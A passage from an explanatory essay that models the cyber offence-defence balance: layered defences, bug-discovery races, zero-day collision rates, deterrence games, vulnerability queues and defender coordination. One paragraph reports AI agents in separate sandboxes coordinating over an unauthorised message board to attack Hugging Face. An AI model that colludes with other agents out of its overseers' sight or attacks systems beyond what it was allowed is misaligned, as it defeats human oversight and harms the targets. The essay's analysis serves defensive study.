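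In Lohn's example there are 100,000 attackers, and ln(100,000) is about 11.5. If d and p are both 5%, nd/p equals the number of layers. Fifteen layers give 15 − 11.5 = 3.5, which meets the condition, and by his full formula, the chance of any breach is 4.4%. When the difference is exactly 1, the chance is still about 31%. Lohn says that a defence acceptable in practice should exceed 1 by a few.

These figures are too favourable to the defenders because they assume that every attacker makes the average number of attempts. In fact the number varies, and some attackers beat a layer after only a few failures that could be detected. An attacker that fails exactly 19 times at a layer escapes detection there 38% of the time. Averaged over all possible numbers of failures, the chance is p/(1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)), or 51%. Over 15 layers, this raises each attacker's chance of getting through from one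 in 2.2 million to about one in 22,000, so four or five out of 100,000 attackers would succeed on average.

| Defences against 100,000 learning attackers | Chance of a breach by Lohn's formula | Chance with luck included |
|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, p = 5%, d = 5% | 4.4% | 99% |
| 30 layers instead of 15 | 0.000002% | 0.02% |
| d = 10% instead of 5% | 0.000001% | 1.2% |
| p = 2.5% instead of 5% | 0.000001% | 0.9% |

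The defenders need 22 layers, rather than 15, to bring the chance below 5%. The condition becomes roughly n × ln(1 + d/p) − ln(N_A) > 1. Lohn's main conclusion still holds, since the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attackers. But better detection and stronger layers, which raise d/p, no longer help as much as adding layers, because the condition now depends on the logarithm of 1 + d/p. Raising d/p tenfold, from 1 to 10, makes each layer worth only about three and a half times as much.

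The corrected formula also connects the two kinds of attacker. If the defenders caught every failed attempt, an intruder would have to beat each layer on the first try, which has probability p^n, as in the blockade. An intruder whose failures were never caught would eventually get through any number of layers.

Lohn assumes that attackers do not share what they learn, because defenders might be listening. That assumption looks weaker after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face over an unauthorised message board, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, used the board and that 700 joined the attack. If attackers pool their discoveries, the 285 attempts can come from 285 different agents, and catching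 one of them does little to reduce the threat. The defence then depends on whether repairing the flaw keeps out all the others. Lohn also leaves out this benefit of repairs, although he notes that patching a flaw after one attack would stop everyone else who had found it.

### When both sides invest more

Lohn mostly asks how many layers offset a larger attack. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. Earlier writers often treated it as a fixed ratio, so that if $1 million of defence offsets $3 million of attack, $2 million offsets $6 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio changes with the amount spent.

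In their model, software has a fixed number of vulnerabilities, and each side finds some of them at random, in proportion to its effort. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If there are ten vulnerabilities, and the attacker finds *a* of them and the defender finds *b*, the attacker can expect to have *a* × (10 − *b*)/10 left to use. That is 0.9 if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 again if each finds nine, and zero if each finds all ten.

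More investment on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The number of vulnerabilities the attacker must find to expect one it can use rises slowly at first, then steeply. If the defender has found five of ten vulnerabilities, the attacker must find two, but if the defender has found nine, the attacker must find all ten. AI tools that make vulnerabilities easier to find act like extra investment by both sides, so they could help the attacker before they help the defender. As in Lohn's thought experiment, however, the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same vulnerabilities.

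Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasion. A defender spreads its army evenly along a front of ten sectors, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength in a sector to break through. Each sector has room for a limited number of troops. The attacker breaks through by crowding into sectors that the defender holds thinly. It gets the most troops through when both armies are large enough to fill two or three sectors, and none when both are large enough to fill five.

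The pattern appears when four conditions hold:

- Full protection at any one point stops attacks there.
- A large enough investment gives the defender full protection at every point.
- At some smaller investment, the attacker can find a point that the defender has covered less well.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but achieves something if it succeeds at even one.

Missile defence probably breaks the second condition, because a ship cannot surround itself with enough interceptors to block every path. Suppose that the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target. Ten missiles then produce one hit on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, the average rises to ten hits, so more investment by both sides helps only the attacker.

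A missile with two interceptors assigned to it gets through 1% of the time, by the same arithmetic as one of Lohn's attempts against two layers that each fail 10% of the time. But the ship uses up interceptors on each missile, while a layer such as a firewall acts against every attempt. That is the only reason Lohn's defenders can offset a million times as many attempts with a few more layers.

AI defenders can resemble either one. Fixing a flaw in the scanner's software protects it against every later attempt to exploit that flaw, at no further cost. An AI system that investigates each suspicious login uses computing power on every attempt, so its computing costs rise with the number of attempts even if the number of layers barely changes. A defender could have enough layers by Lohn's formula but be unable to afford to run them.

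Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimism about high investment also depends on the defender being able to cover everything. They assume that the contest has only one round and that no new vulnerabilities appear during it. They say defenders would have a decisive advantage in the long run if their tools could find a large majority of the flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, show why new flaws matter so much. Before turning to the Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds, they model a simpler process of testing and repair. They assume that each round has at least a probability ε of discovering any given unrepaired attack, that repairs work, and that later updates never undo them. If the list of possible attacks is finite, defenders eventually repair every attack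 with probability 1. For 1,000 possible attacks and an ε of 1%, the paper's bound gives at least a 99% chance of finishing within 1,152 rounds.

If the list of attacks keeps growing without limit, defenders still repair each one eventually, but some attack can remain open at every moment. For example, a defender that repairs one attack a day from an endless list will reach any given attack but never finish. AI systems that read text may face such a list, because longer inputs allow attacks that don't fit in shorter ones. Majumdar and Chavan therefore warn that eventual protection against each attack does not mean the current risk is negligible.

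Some defenders may also fail to increase their investment at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines the offence-defence balance for organisations that lag in cyber defence, which may include many hospitals. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, if a hospital still finds only two of its ten vulnerabilities while AI helps the attacker find all ten instead of two, the expected number of usable flaws rises from 1.6 to 8, and the hospital never reaches the later stage that favours defenders.

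### Layers that are missing, and layers that get in the way

Lohn's formulas assume that layers fail independently, so layers that share a flaw give less protection than their number suggests. The 2019 paper adjusts for this with an extra factor for each added layer, but setting that factor would require measuring how often real layers fail together.

An attacker may also find a route with hardly any layers. Lohn defines p as the chance that a layer fails or is irrelevant, and most of a hospital's defences are irrelevant when an attacker phones the help desk and persuades staff to reset a surgeon's password. Web servers like those affected by Heartbleed may also have few layers. With a single layer that fails 5% of the time, 100 varied attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing a breach. To hold that chance at 0.1% against 100,000 attempts, that layer would have to fail no more than about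 once in 100 million attempts. The hospital should therefore count the layers on its weakest route rather than the security products it owns.

Adding layers also makes a system harder to use. Lohn mentions that layers can slow processes down, annoy users and add expense, but he doesn't include these effects in the 2026 formulas. If each layer wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, independently of the others, 15 layers block 14% of them and 26 layers block 23%. Forty layers block 33%, and a hospital couldn't function if its doctors' requests for patient records failed that often.

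These costs change which layers are worth buying. On the 2019 price curve, the cheapest choice was layers that fail about 37% of the time. If each layer also imposes a burden on its users worth four times the purchase price of one of those layers, the cheapest choice becomes layers that fail about 11% of the time, and the hospital needs fewer than half as many. AI could lower the burden by checking false alarms that staff have no time for. Lohn suggests that defenders could then make their alarms more sensitive, which would make their existing layers harder to get past.

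## Who finds the next flaw first, and who repairs it in time?

A layer's chance of failing rises when an attacker finds a new flaw in it, and falls when a defender finds that flaw first and repairs it. Which side finds a flaw first depends on how many flaws there are, how hard each one is to find, and how much each side searches.

### A million bugs

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson showed that a defender can search 10,000 times as much as an attacker and still lose. He imagined that Windows 2000 had a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal the list of informers from the British Army's computer. He has a day job, so he can test Windows for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian works for the British Army and has to find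 the bugs before Paddy does. With the source code, dozens of PhDs and information from allied governments, Brian gets 10 million hours of testing a year.

Paddy, the attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year. The product has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average, so he finds about one a year. Brian, the defender, finds 10,000 a year, but that is 1% of the million, so there is only a 1% chance that Paddy's bug is among them. The 2001 paper gives these figures as 100,000 and 10%, which don't follow from its other numbers. Anderson gives the correct ones in "System Evaluation and Assurance", a chapter of his 2008 textbook. In that version, Brian drafts 50,000 computer science graduates and reaches 100 million hours of testing a year. He still needs ten years to put in the billion hours that it takes on average to find a particular bug, and by then Paddy has found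 nine more.

If a given bug takes M hours to find on average, a defender who tests for D hours has a chance of 1 − e^(−D/M) of finding it, however many other bugs the program has. The attacker needs only one bug and can use any of them, so in a program with N bugs, the attacker finds one after M/N hours on average. Extra bugs therefore speed up the attacker without making the defender any more likely to have already found the bug the attacker finds.

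If Windows instead has only 10,000 bugs, each 100 times easier to find, M is 10 million hours. Paddy still finds one a year. Brian's D/M is now 1, so his chance of finding Paddy's bug within the year rises to 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. With ten times as much testing, he would be almost certain to find it, whereas in the original example his chance would still be less than 10%.

Anderson considered several ways out of this problem. If only 1% of the bugs were useful to an attacker, Paddy would need 100 volunteers, or a grey market in which to swap discoveries, but Brian's chance of having found a given bug would still be 1%. A single repair may also remove many bugs. If 90% of the vulnerabilities are stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, and a new compiler traps them all, they count as one vulnerability in the model. Anderson added in 2008 that programmers had taken many years to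 "sort-of-not-quite fix" that one. He recommended making the part that security depends on small enough to check completely. A hospital could do this for a gateway that passes patient records between two networks, but not for all the software on its staff's computers.

Finding 10,000 bugs a year also means sending 27 reports a day to whoever has to repair them, and Anderson expected Microsoft to start ignoring Brian's messages.

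### Sparse or dense?

Anderson's million bugs are an example of dense vulnerabilities, and the 10,000 easier ones are sparse by comparison. If vulnerabilities are dense, repairs hardly slow an attacker down. After Brian has repaired everything he found in his first year, Paddy needs only 1% longer to find his next bug. In the sparse case, Brian's first year of repairs removes 63% of the bugs, and Paddy needs 2.7 years to find his next one. Mozilla's claim that the defects in Firefox are finite, and that defenders can find them all, assumes they are sparse.

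The overlap between two independent searches gives a clue to how many flaws a piece of software has, including those nobody has found. A reader's comment on Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015) discusses the security specialist Dan Geer's comparison with counting frogs in a pond. A biologist catches some frogs, marks and releases them, and later checks how many frogs in a second catch have marks. Similarly, if two teams independently find 100 flaws each and ten are the same, each team has probably found about a tenth of all the flaws, so there are about 1,000. If 50 are the same, there are only about 200.

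The reader pointed out that releasing a frog corresponds to leaving a flaw unreported, which a defender wants to avoid. In another reader's experience, a project's security patches arrive at a constant rate, but almost all of them fix newly released code. A steady stream of patches is therefore weak evidence that the older code has many flaws.

Testers can also plant errors to estimate how many real ones remain. In an example from Anderson's textbook, a tester finds 70 of 100 planted errors, along with 70 real ones. That suggests about 30 real errors remain, though Anderson warned that the number is almost always higher, because undiscovered errors tend to differ from those already found. He used the numbers of errors found by different reviewers to estimate how many were in the book's first edition. He expected about three dozen of any substance, and knew of sixteen after seven years and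 25,000 copies.

All these estimates assume that the two searches are independent. If two copies of the same AI model find almost the same 100 flaws, the estimate will be that hardly any others exist, even though both copies may have missed the same ones. Defenders using this method should compare searches that differ as much as possible.

### Finding the same flaw twice

Anderson's 1% and 63% are the chances that defenders independently find a flaw that an attacker already has. Researchers have tried to measure this for zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a conference talk on her research at the American research institute RAND, Ablon (2017) defined the collision rate as the percentage of vulnerabilities that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. Herr, Ablon and colleagues (2017) noted that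 little public research existed on the subject in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a panel at the same conference.

RAND had unusual access to data on flaws that were still secret. It found that outsiders discover only about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-day vulnerabilities within a year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. If an attacker holds the stockpile and the outsiders are defenders, 5.7% corresponds to Brian's chance of finding Paddy's bug. That is several times Anderson's 1%, but much closer to 1% than to 63%.

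The flaws also last a long time. The Intercept (2017) reports an average life expectancy of 6.9 years in RAND's data, with about a quarter of the exploits lasting a decade or longer and another quarter less than 18 months. The researchers found no pattern in which ones lasted. Neither severe vulnerabilities nor those in widely available programs disappeared faster than others, so a hospital has less reason to hope that other people's searching will protect it from the worst flaws.

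An employee of Exodus, a company that supplies exploits, told Motherboard that in his experience their average shelf life was closer to one year, with a minimum of a month and a maximum of three years. If exploits stop working at a constant rate, an average life of one year means that 63% of them stop working within the year, the same share as in the sparse version of Anderson's example. But a short life doesn't prove that others found the flaw, since a software upgrade can remove it by accident. Accidental removal may also explain a gap in RAND's results. An average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13% of exploits stop working in the first year, more than twice the share that outsiders discover.

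Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises two further doubts about the RAND figures. The dataset is small and may be unusual, and it records when a vulnerability becomes public, not when another secret service finds it and keeps it secret. The second problem matters most to a government deciding whether to disclose a flaw it has found. Public discovery is closer to the right measure of the defenders' chances, because most defenders can't repair a flaw that somebody else is keeping secret.

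Those who find a flaw may have good reasons not to report it. Anderson imagined the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff discover a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, while staying silent would allow operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency would also get credit for its own successful operations, and might never learn of the foreign operations that a report would have prevented. In his view a small country has an even stronger incentive to attack, because it has fewer citizens to protect and more foreigners to spy on. Finding a flaw helps the defense only if it leads to a repair, so Brian's 10 million hours of searching would help less if agencies like this one did some of it.

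The RAND figures describe searches by people and may be a poor guide to searches by AI. Claude Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw after it had survived for 27 years, so a flaw that people have missed for years won't necessarily stay hidden from AI. If attackers and defenders use the same few models, they may also find the same flaws more often than independent human teams did, which would favour whichever side ran the model first.

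### When everyone searches faster

Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) is about whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders more. A simple argument in the paper suggests that better search tools favour neither side. Some bugs are harder to find than others, and testers find the easy ones first. After t hours of testing, they have removed most of the bugs that take less than t hours to find. The chance that another hour of testing turns up a failure is then about K/t, where K depends on the code's initial quality. Engineers have a rule of thumb that software meant to run for a million hours between failures needs a million hours of testing.

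Suppose every bug had been seven times harder to find from the start. The same hours of testing would have removed fewer bugs, but each remaining bug would take an attacker seven times longer to find. The two effects cancel, so the chance of finding a bug in the next hour is still K/t. By this reasoning, anything that makes flaws easier or harder to find helps attackers and defenders equally.

AI, however, arrived after people had already tested most of the software in use. Suppose they have tested a program for a million hours and K is 1, so an attacker needs another million hours on average to find a flaw. With an AI system that searches 100 times faster than a person, the attacker would need only 10,000 hours. If the defenders then test the program with the same system for t hours and repair what they find, the attacker's average rises to 10,000 + t hours, so the defenders need 990,000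 hours of AI testing to bring it back to a million. The new tool therefore helps the attacker at first, and the defenders recover only as fast as they use it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, too, attackers benefit first and defenders later. Early access would let the defenders do some of this testing before attackers have the tool, as Mozilla did with an early version of Mythos Preview.

Anderson listed several reasons why the two sides might not be equal in practice. After one person has tested software until it seems reliable, a second person often finds several new bugs right away. Testing is also boring, so volunteers may neglect a component such as the driver for a smartcard reader while an enemy government examines it closely. Anderson doubted that such focus alone gives the attacker an edge, unless the attacker is better than the defenders at guessing where the bugs are. He was more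 worried about having many bugs that are each very hard to find, as in his 2001 example.

### Repairing every flaw

Majumdar and Chavan prove that defenders eventually repair the flaws behind every attack in a finite list, provided they keep discovering them, their repairs work and later updates don't undo those repairs. None of these conditions is easy to meet.

The testers may prefer some attacks to others, as long as each attack keeps its minimum chance ε of discovery per round. Their chance of finding an attack may even decline over time, but not too quickly. If it is 1/t in round t, starting with the second round, the attack has a 1/n chance of still being open after round n, so the defenders eventually find it. If it is 1/t², there is a 50% chance that they never find it. A hospital that keeps testing its old scanner software, but less each year, could therefore miss a flaw forever.

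Repairs can be slow. Anderson cited a study of IBM's mainframes that found the company fixed bugs the eighth time somebody reported them. His own team once gave a company nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent that time arguing about which department was to blame. Failed repairs only slow the defenders down, as long as they don't break anything that worked before. If half of the repairs work, for example, the defenders need about twice as many rounds.

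The remaining condition, which the paper calls retention, fails whenever an update brings back an old flaw. According to Anderson's textbook, software engineers reckon that rewriting code brings back about 20% of the old bugs unless automated tests check for them. AI systems have a similar problem, because further training can weaken safeguards from earlier training. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping every accepted attack and testing each new version of the defence against all of them. The tests should also include harmless requests that the defence must let through, because otherwise a system that blocked everything would pass.

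If all the conditions hold, the chance that one particular attack is still open after t rounds is at most (1 − ε)^t, which is no more than e^(−εt). The chance that at least one of N attacks is still open can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most:

N × e^(−εt)

This holds even if the discoveries aren't independent. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of N, but in proportion to 1/ε, so how hard each attack is to find matters much more than how many attacks there are. In Anderson's example, Brian has about a 1% chance each year of finding any given bug, and the formula guarantees him a 99% chance of having found all million only after about 1,840 years. In the version with 10,000 bugs, each 100 times easier to find, he needs about 14 years. Almost all of the improvement comes from the bugs being easier to find, because with 10,000 bugs of the original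 difficulty he would still need about 1,380 years.

Repairs that cover a whole family of attacks also save a lot of time. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and each round tests one at random. If each repair stops only the attack found in that round, stopping all 1,000 takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks belong to ten families of 100 and each repair stops a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds. Defenders who can work out the cause of each attack therefore have a great advantage over those who block one example at a time. A large family that testers rarely come across can still go unrepaired for a long time.

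When the attack surface keeps growing, the bound applies only to the part that already exists. Suppose that 50 new vulnerabilities appear in a hospital's systems each year at random times, and that its defenders take an average of a year to find and repair each one. They eventually repair every vulnerability, but about 50 are open at any moment, and the chance that none is open is practically zero. To be free of known and unknown flaws even half the time, they would have to cut the average time to find and repair a vulnerability to about five days.

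Break-ins also count as discoveries in these theorems, because they show the defenders which attack works. The defenders can then prevent a repeat, but the first victim has already suffered the loss, and eventual repair does not help if that loss is irreversible.

### Making the search unprofitable

Defenders don't need to find every flaw if attackers decide that looking for one isn't worth it. In Majumdar and Chavan's Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a level of protection before the attacker decides how hard to search.

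The game concerns a single vulnerability. The attacker chooses an amount of effort *a*, and each unit of effort finds the vulnerability at rate r, so the attacker finds it at rate ra. The defender finds and removes it at rate m. As long as neither has found it, the attacker's share of the combined rate is ra/(ra + m), and this is also the chance p that the attacker finds it first:

p = ra/(ra + m)

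If the attacker's rate is one discovery a year and the defender's is three, for example, the attacker wins a quarter of the time.

An attacker that wins the race gains v per unit of time until the defender notices and repairs the damage, which happens at rate μ. On average this takes 1/μ, so a successful attack is worth v/μ. Each unit of effort costs c_A, and the attacker pays in advance. Its expected profit is therefore:

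(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c_A × a

When the attacker is making almost no effort, a little more raises its chance of winning by r/m per unit. That extra effort is worth vr/(mμ) and costs c_A. Every further unit adds less than the one before, so if the first doesn't pay, none does. The attacker therefore stays away when:

mμ ≥ vr/c_A

Defenders can meet this condition by finding flaws faster, repairing break-ins faster, or both. Anything that makes attacks more rewarding, more productive or cheaper makes the condition harder to meet.

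If the defenders' mμ is less than θ = vr/c_A, the attacker searches until another unit of effort would cost as much as it brings in. Its chance of breaking in is then 1 − √(mμ/θ). When mμ is 81% of θ, that chance is 10%. If AI makes the attacker's searches four times as productive and the defenders don't change, θ quadruples and the chance rises to 55%. The defenders can bring it back to 10% by quadrupling mμ, for instance by doubling both m and μ.

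In general, if AI makes the attacker's searches k times as productive, r and θ both rise k-fold, and the chance of a break-in stays the same only if mμ also rises k-fold. If the attacker becomes 100 times as productive, a defender that can improve both rates only has to find flaws ten times faster and repair them ten times faster, but one that can't speed up its repairs would have to find flaws 100 times faster. AI can also raise θ by lowering the attacker's costs. If it doubles productivity and cuts the cost of effort to a tenth, θ rises 20-fold.

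The defender may decide that deterrence costs too much. In the model, if the speed of repair is fixed, a defender that isn't already safe should pay for full deterrence only if one unit of m costs no more than Lc_A/(2vr), where L is its loss per unit of time while an intruder is inside. If r rises k-fold, this limit falls to 1/k of its earlier value. So unless AI also makes discovery much cheaper for defenders, a hospital that could once afford to deter attackers may do better to accept some break-ins.

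Faster repair limits the harm even when an attacker breaks in. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, two defenders each suffer a break-in 58% of the time. The one that invested only in discovery is under an intruder's control for an average of 0.58 units of time per vulnerability, compared with 0.25 for the one that also invested in repair. Majumdar and Chavan chose the numbers as illustrations, not from data on real attacks.

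The case for deterrence depends on two assumptions that don't hold for many attackers. One is that the attacker gains more the longer it stays. A thief who copies a hospital's patient records gets everything within hours, and repairing the flaw afterwards doesn't reduce the thief's gain. If the whole gain V comes at once, the same derivation gives the condition m ≥ Vr/c_A, which doesn't depend on μ, so the defenders must match a k-fold rise in the attacker's productivity through discovery alone.

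The other assumption is that the attacker weighs costs against gains. Governments may not, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't paying for their own computing. For an attacker whose effort is fixed, p is ra/(ra + m). Again, m has to rise k-fold to keep p steady, and no amount of defence brings p to zero.

### Queues of unrepaired flaws

The race concerns one vulnerability, but real defenders face a steady flow of them and can't work on them all at once. Two models from 2026 treat the open vulnerabilities as a queue. They give different results for what happens when both sides use AI, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what AI speeds up.

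*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models vulnerabilities as a queue. A vulnerability joins the queue when somebody creates or discovers it, and leaves when the defenders patch it or an attacker first exploits it. The defenders have a fixed patching capacity, while attackers exploit more vulnerabilities when more are open. In one example, five vulnerabilities arrive per unit of time, the defenders can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. If AI makes attacks, patching and the arrival of new vulnerabilities all four times as fast, successful exploits also rise fourfold, to 8.24. If patching stays at its old speed while the other two speed up fourfold, successful exploits rise to 13.23.

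The reported figures must be too low. Every vulnerability leaves the queue by being either patched or exploited, so if five arrive and the defenders can patch at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5 in the long run. Similarly, they must exploit at least 10 when both sides use AI and at least 17.5 when only the attackers do. The pattern still holds, with exploits rising fourfold in the first case and roughly sevenfold in the second. According to the paper's introduction, exploits can rise more than proportionally even when both sides speed up equally, but the paper's own example doesn't show this.

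When both sides use AI in this model, attackers exploit the same share of vulnerabilities as before, and exploits rise only because there are more vulnerabilities. If new ones kept arriving at the old rate while both sides became four times as fast, defenders could patch 10 per unit of time with only five arriving, and under the model's rules exploits would fall from about 2.5 to about 0.1. So it matters a great deal why more vulnerabilities arrive. The higher rate can continue indefinitely if AI is writing more flawed code, but not if AI is only uncovering old flaws faster, because those will eventually run out, and sooner if they are sparse.

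In the other model, from *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, attackers attract more attackers. The growth rate of their number at an open vulnerability is the rate at which each attacker draws in others minus the rate at which attackers exploit the flaw and leave. The average number of exploits per vulnerability stays finite only if the defenders' discovery rate and their spare patching capacity both exceed this growth rate. Spare patching capacity is the rate at which defenders can patch flaws minus the rate at which new flaws arrive.

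The table shows how the paper's example changes as AI speeds up each side. The rows for no AI and for both sides twice as fast come from the paper, and the other rows apply its formula to the same starting figures.

| Attack speed | Defence speed | Growth of the crowd | Discovery rate | Spare patching capacity | Average exploits per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
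| 1.125 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | unlimited |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | unlimited |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 1.70 | 7 |

If only attackers improve, a 12.5% increase is enough to remove the limit on exploits. If both sides improve by 25%, the number of exploits falls by almost half, because the defenders' spare capacity more than doubles. But if both become twice as fast, the crowd's growth rate rises almost fourfold and overtakes the rate of discovery. This follows from the model's assumption that AI draws attackers in twice as fast but doesn't make them leave any sooner. To get back to 34 exploits per vulnerability, the defenders would have to become about 2.27 times as fast. Equal progress can therefore help or hurt defenders, depending on how far it goes and which of their jobs is the slowest.

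The average number of exploits per vulnerability can be unlimited even though the defenders repair most vulnerabilities early. This happens if the number of attackers exploiting an open vulnerability grows faster than the share of vulnerabilities still open shrinks, because a few very old ones then account for so many exploits that the average has no limit. In reality the number of attackers is limited, and in another version of the model, where their interest fades over time, the average stays finite. The result is best read as a warning that the slowest repairs can matter more than the typical one.

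Data from real software make that warning more serious. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* assumes that the share of vulnerabilities still open shrinks exponentially. Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 vulnerabilities in 260 open-source projects and found that repair times had a heavy tail, with very long delays much more common than an exponential pattern would predict. If the share still open shrinks only as a power of time, a crowd that grows exponentially at any rate will eventually outgrow that decline, even if every repair were twice as fast.

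Matching effort to the backlog may help more. In simulations based on the same data, Yun and colleagues trained a program to adjust the amount of patching to the number of open vulnerabilities. The program reduced that number by more than 90% on average without increasing the total patching budget. But the simulations let effort move freely from one time to another and treat all vulnerabilities alike. A volunteer who maintains one open-source project usually can't save spare hours for a busy month or use them to repair somebody else's code.

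## What do defenders gain by cooperating?

A volunteer who has no time to repair somebody else's code can still pass on a warning with almost no effort. When one attacker has many targets, shared warnings can prevent most of the damage.

### Shared warnings

Suppose an attacker uses one exploit on 100 hospitals in turn, and each hospital has a 5% chance of detecting and stopping the attempt. If the hospitals share nothing, the attacker breaches about 95 of them. If instead the first hospital to detect the attack instantly warns the others, and they all fix the flaw at once, the attacker breaches only about 19. This is because a hospital is now breached only if it and every hospital before it missed the attack. The chance of that is 0.95 for the first hospital, 0.95^2 for the second, and so on, and these chances add up to about 19.

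With 1,000 hospitals, the attacker would break into 950 if the hospitals did not share warnings, but still only about 19 if they did. Sharing warnings prevents more break-ins when the attacker has more targets.

Sharing does nothing for the first hospital attacked, because it doesn't make any hospital better at detecting a new attack. Sharing also helps less when warnings are slow. If the attacker reaches 20 more hospitals before a warning takes effect, about 38 are breached, and if it attacks all 100 at once, 95 are breached. An attacker with a second exploit can also start again when the first stops working. The calculation assumes that each hospital's chance of detecting the attack is independent of the others', but hospitals with the same blind spot would all miss it.

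A hospital's most useful partner may be a supplier rather than another hospital. Lohn notes that large technology companies do much of the work of stopping attacks by monitoring their clients, repairing vulnerabilities and sharing information. National governments can also break into rivals' networks and warn of attacks still being prepared.

### Shared plans

Defenders can also agree before an attack on who will guard what. Game theorists study this with adversarial team games, in which several players share one payoff and a single adversary gains whatever they lose. The players may agree on a strategy beforehand, but each then makes its own random choices without seeing the others'.

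Such a team can guarantee itself at most its payoff in the team-maxmin equilibrium, a concept introduced in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997). In this equilibrium, the team picks the strategies that give it the best result against the adversary's most damaging reply. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), no other Nash equilibrium is better for the team.

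For example, suppose that two AI systems guard two servers, A and B, and that an attack fails only if both systems are watching the server it hits. If the systems share a secret coin toss, they can both watch A on heads and B on tails, which stops half of all attacks. If each tosses its own coin, both watch any given server only a quarter of the time, so they stop only a quarter of attacks. Favouring A would not help, because the attacker would choose B.

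Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, call the ratio between these two results the price of uncorrelation, which is 2 here. They prove that with k team members and m options each, the price can be as high as m^(k−1) but no higher. For example, suppose five defenders stop an attack only if they all choose the attacked server out of three. A shared random choice stops a third of attacks and independent random choices stop one in 243, so the price is 81.

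Defenders that don't plan together at all can do even worse. If both systems always watch A, the attacker always hits B. Neither system can help by moving to B alone, because one guard there is not enough. Two systems that each adjust only their own behaviour could therefore both keep watching A and never stop an attack.

Coordination matters much less if one guard is enough to stop an attack. Suppose the two systems guard three servers, A, B and C. With a shared random choice, they can always watch two different servers, so they stop two thirds of attacks. Without one, they choose independently but can still agree to favor different servers. One system watches A 62% of the time and otherwise B, while the other watches C 62% of the time and otherwise B. B is unguarded 38% of the time (0.62 × 0.62), so each of the three servers has a guard about 62% of the time. The shared choice adds only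 about 5 percentage points, compared with 25 in the two-server example.

AI systems that each patch different machines in a hospital may lose little by not communicating. But if one system must disconnect a scanner at the same moment as another cancels stolen passwords, the two need a common plan.

The systems can store a list of random choices in advance so they don't have to communicate during an attack, but the list must stay secret. In the two-server example, an attacker who knows how the coin landed always hits the other server. If the attacker learns the result with probability s, the shared coin stops (1 − s)/2 of attacks, which is better than independent choices only if s is less than one half.

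A plan made in advance cannot take account of what the defenders see later. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) points out that adding a spy who observes the adversary's moves helps a team whose members can communicate during the game, but not one that can only agree on a joint plan beforehand. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) shows that results on poor coordination between several defenders also apply to a single defender with imperfect recall, meaning one that forgets. An AI system that runs in many separate sessions with no shared memory may therefore need a common plan as much as a team does.

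### Auction, commander or neither

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) tested coordination between language models in a simulated game. Four drones defend a region for 40 seconds against two or four intruders, and a language model makes the decisions for every drone on both sides.

The study compared three ways of organising the defenders. In the commander team, one drone's model gives every defender its task. In the consensus team, each defender bids for tasks, and the defenders exchange bids until no two hold the same task. In the independent team, each defender takes the task it scores highest. The table shows the share of games in which an intruder got through, and how many percentage points that share rose or fell when communication went wrong.

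| Team | Games with a breach | Time that a known intruder had no pursuer | Change with short radio range | Change with one lying defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 15% | 13% | −2 | +5 |
| Independent | 29% | 42% | +12 | +3 |
| Commander | 32% | 14% | +18 | +12 |

Even with perfect communication, at least two of the independent defenders had the same task in 68% of checks, which never happened in the consensus team. The independent defenders all used the same model and scoring formula, so they often chose the same intruder. They lost far more from this overlap than the 5 points lost in the three-server example, probably because they had no agreed habits for dividing up the tasks. Almost all of the consensus team's advantage came from the games with four intruders.

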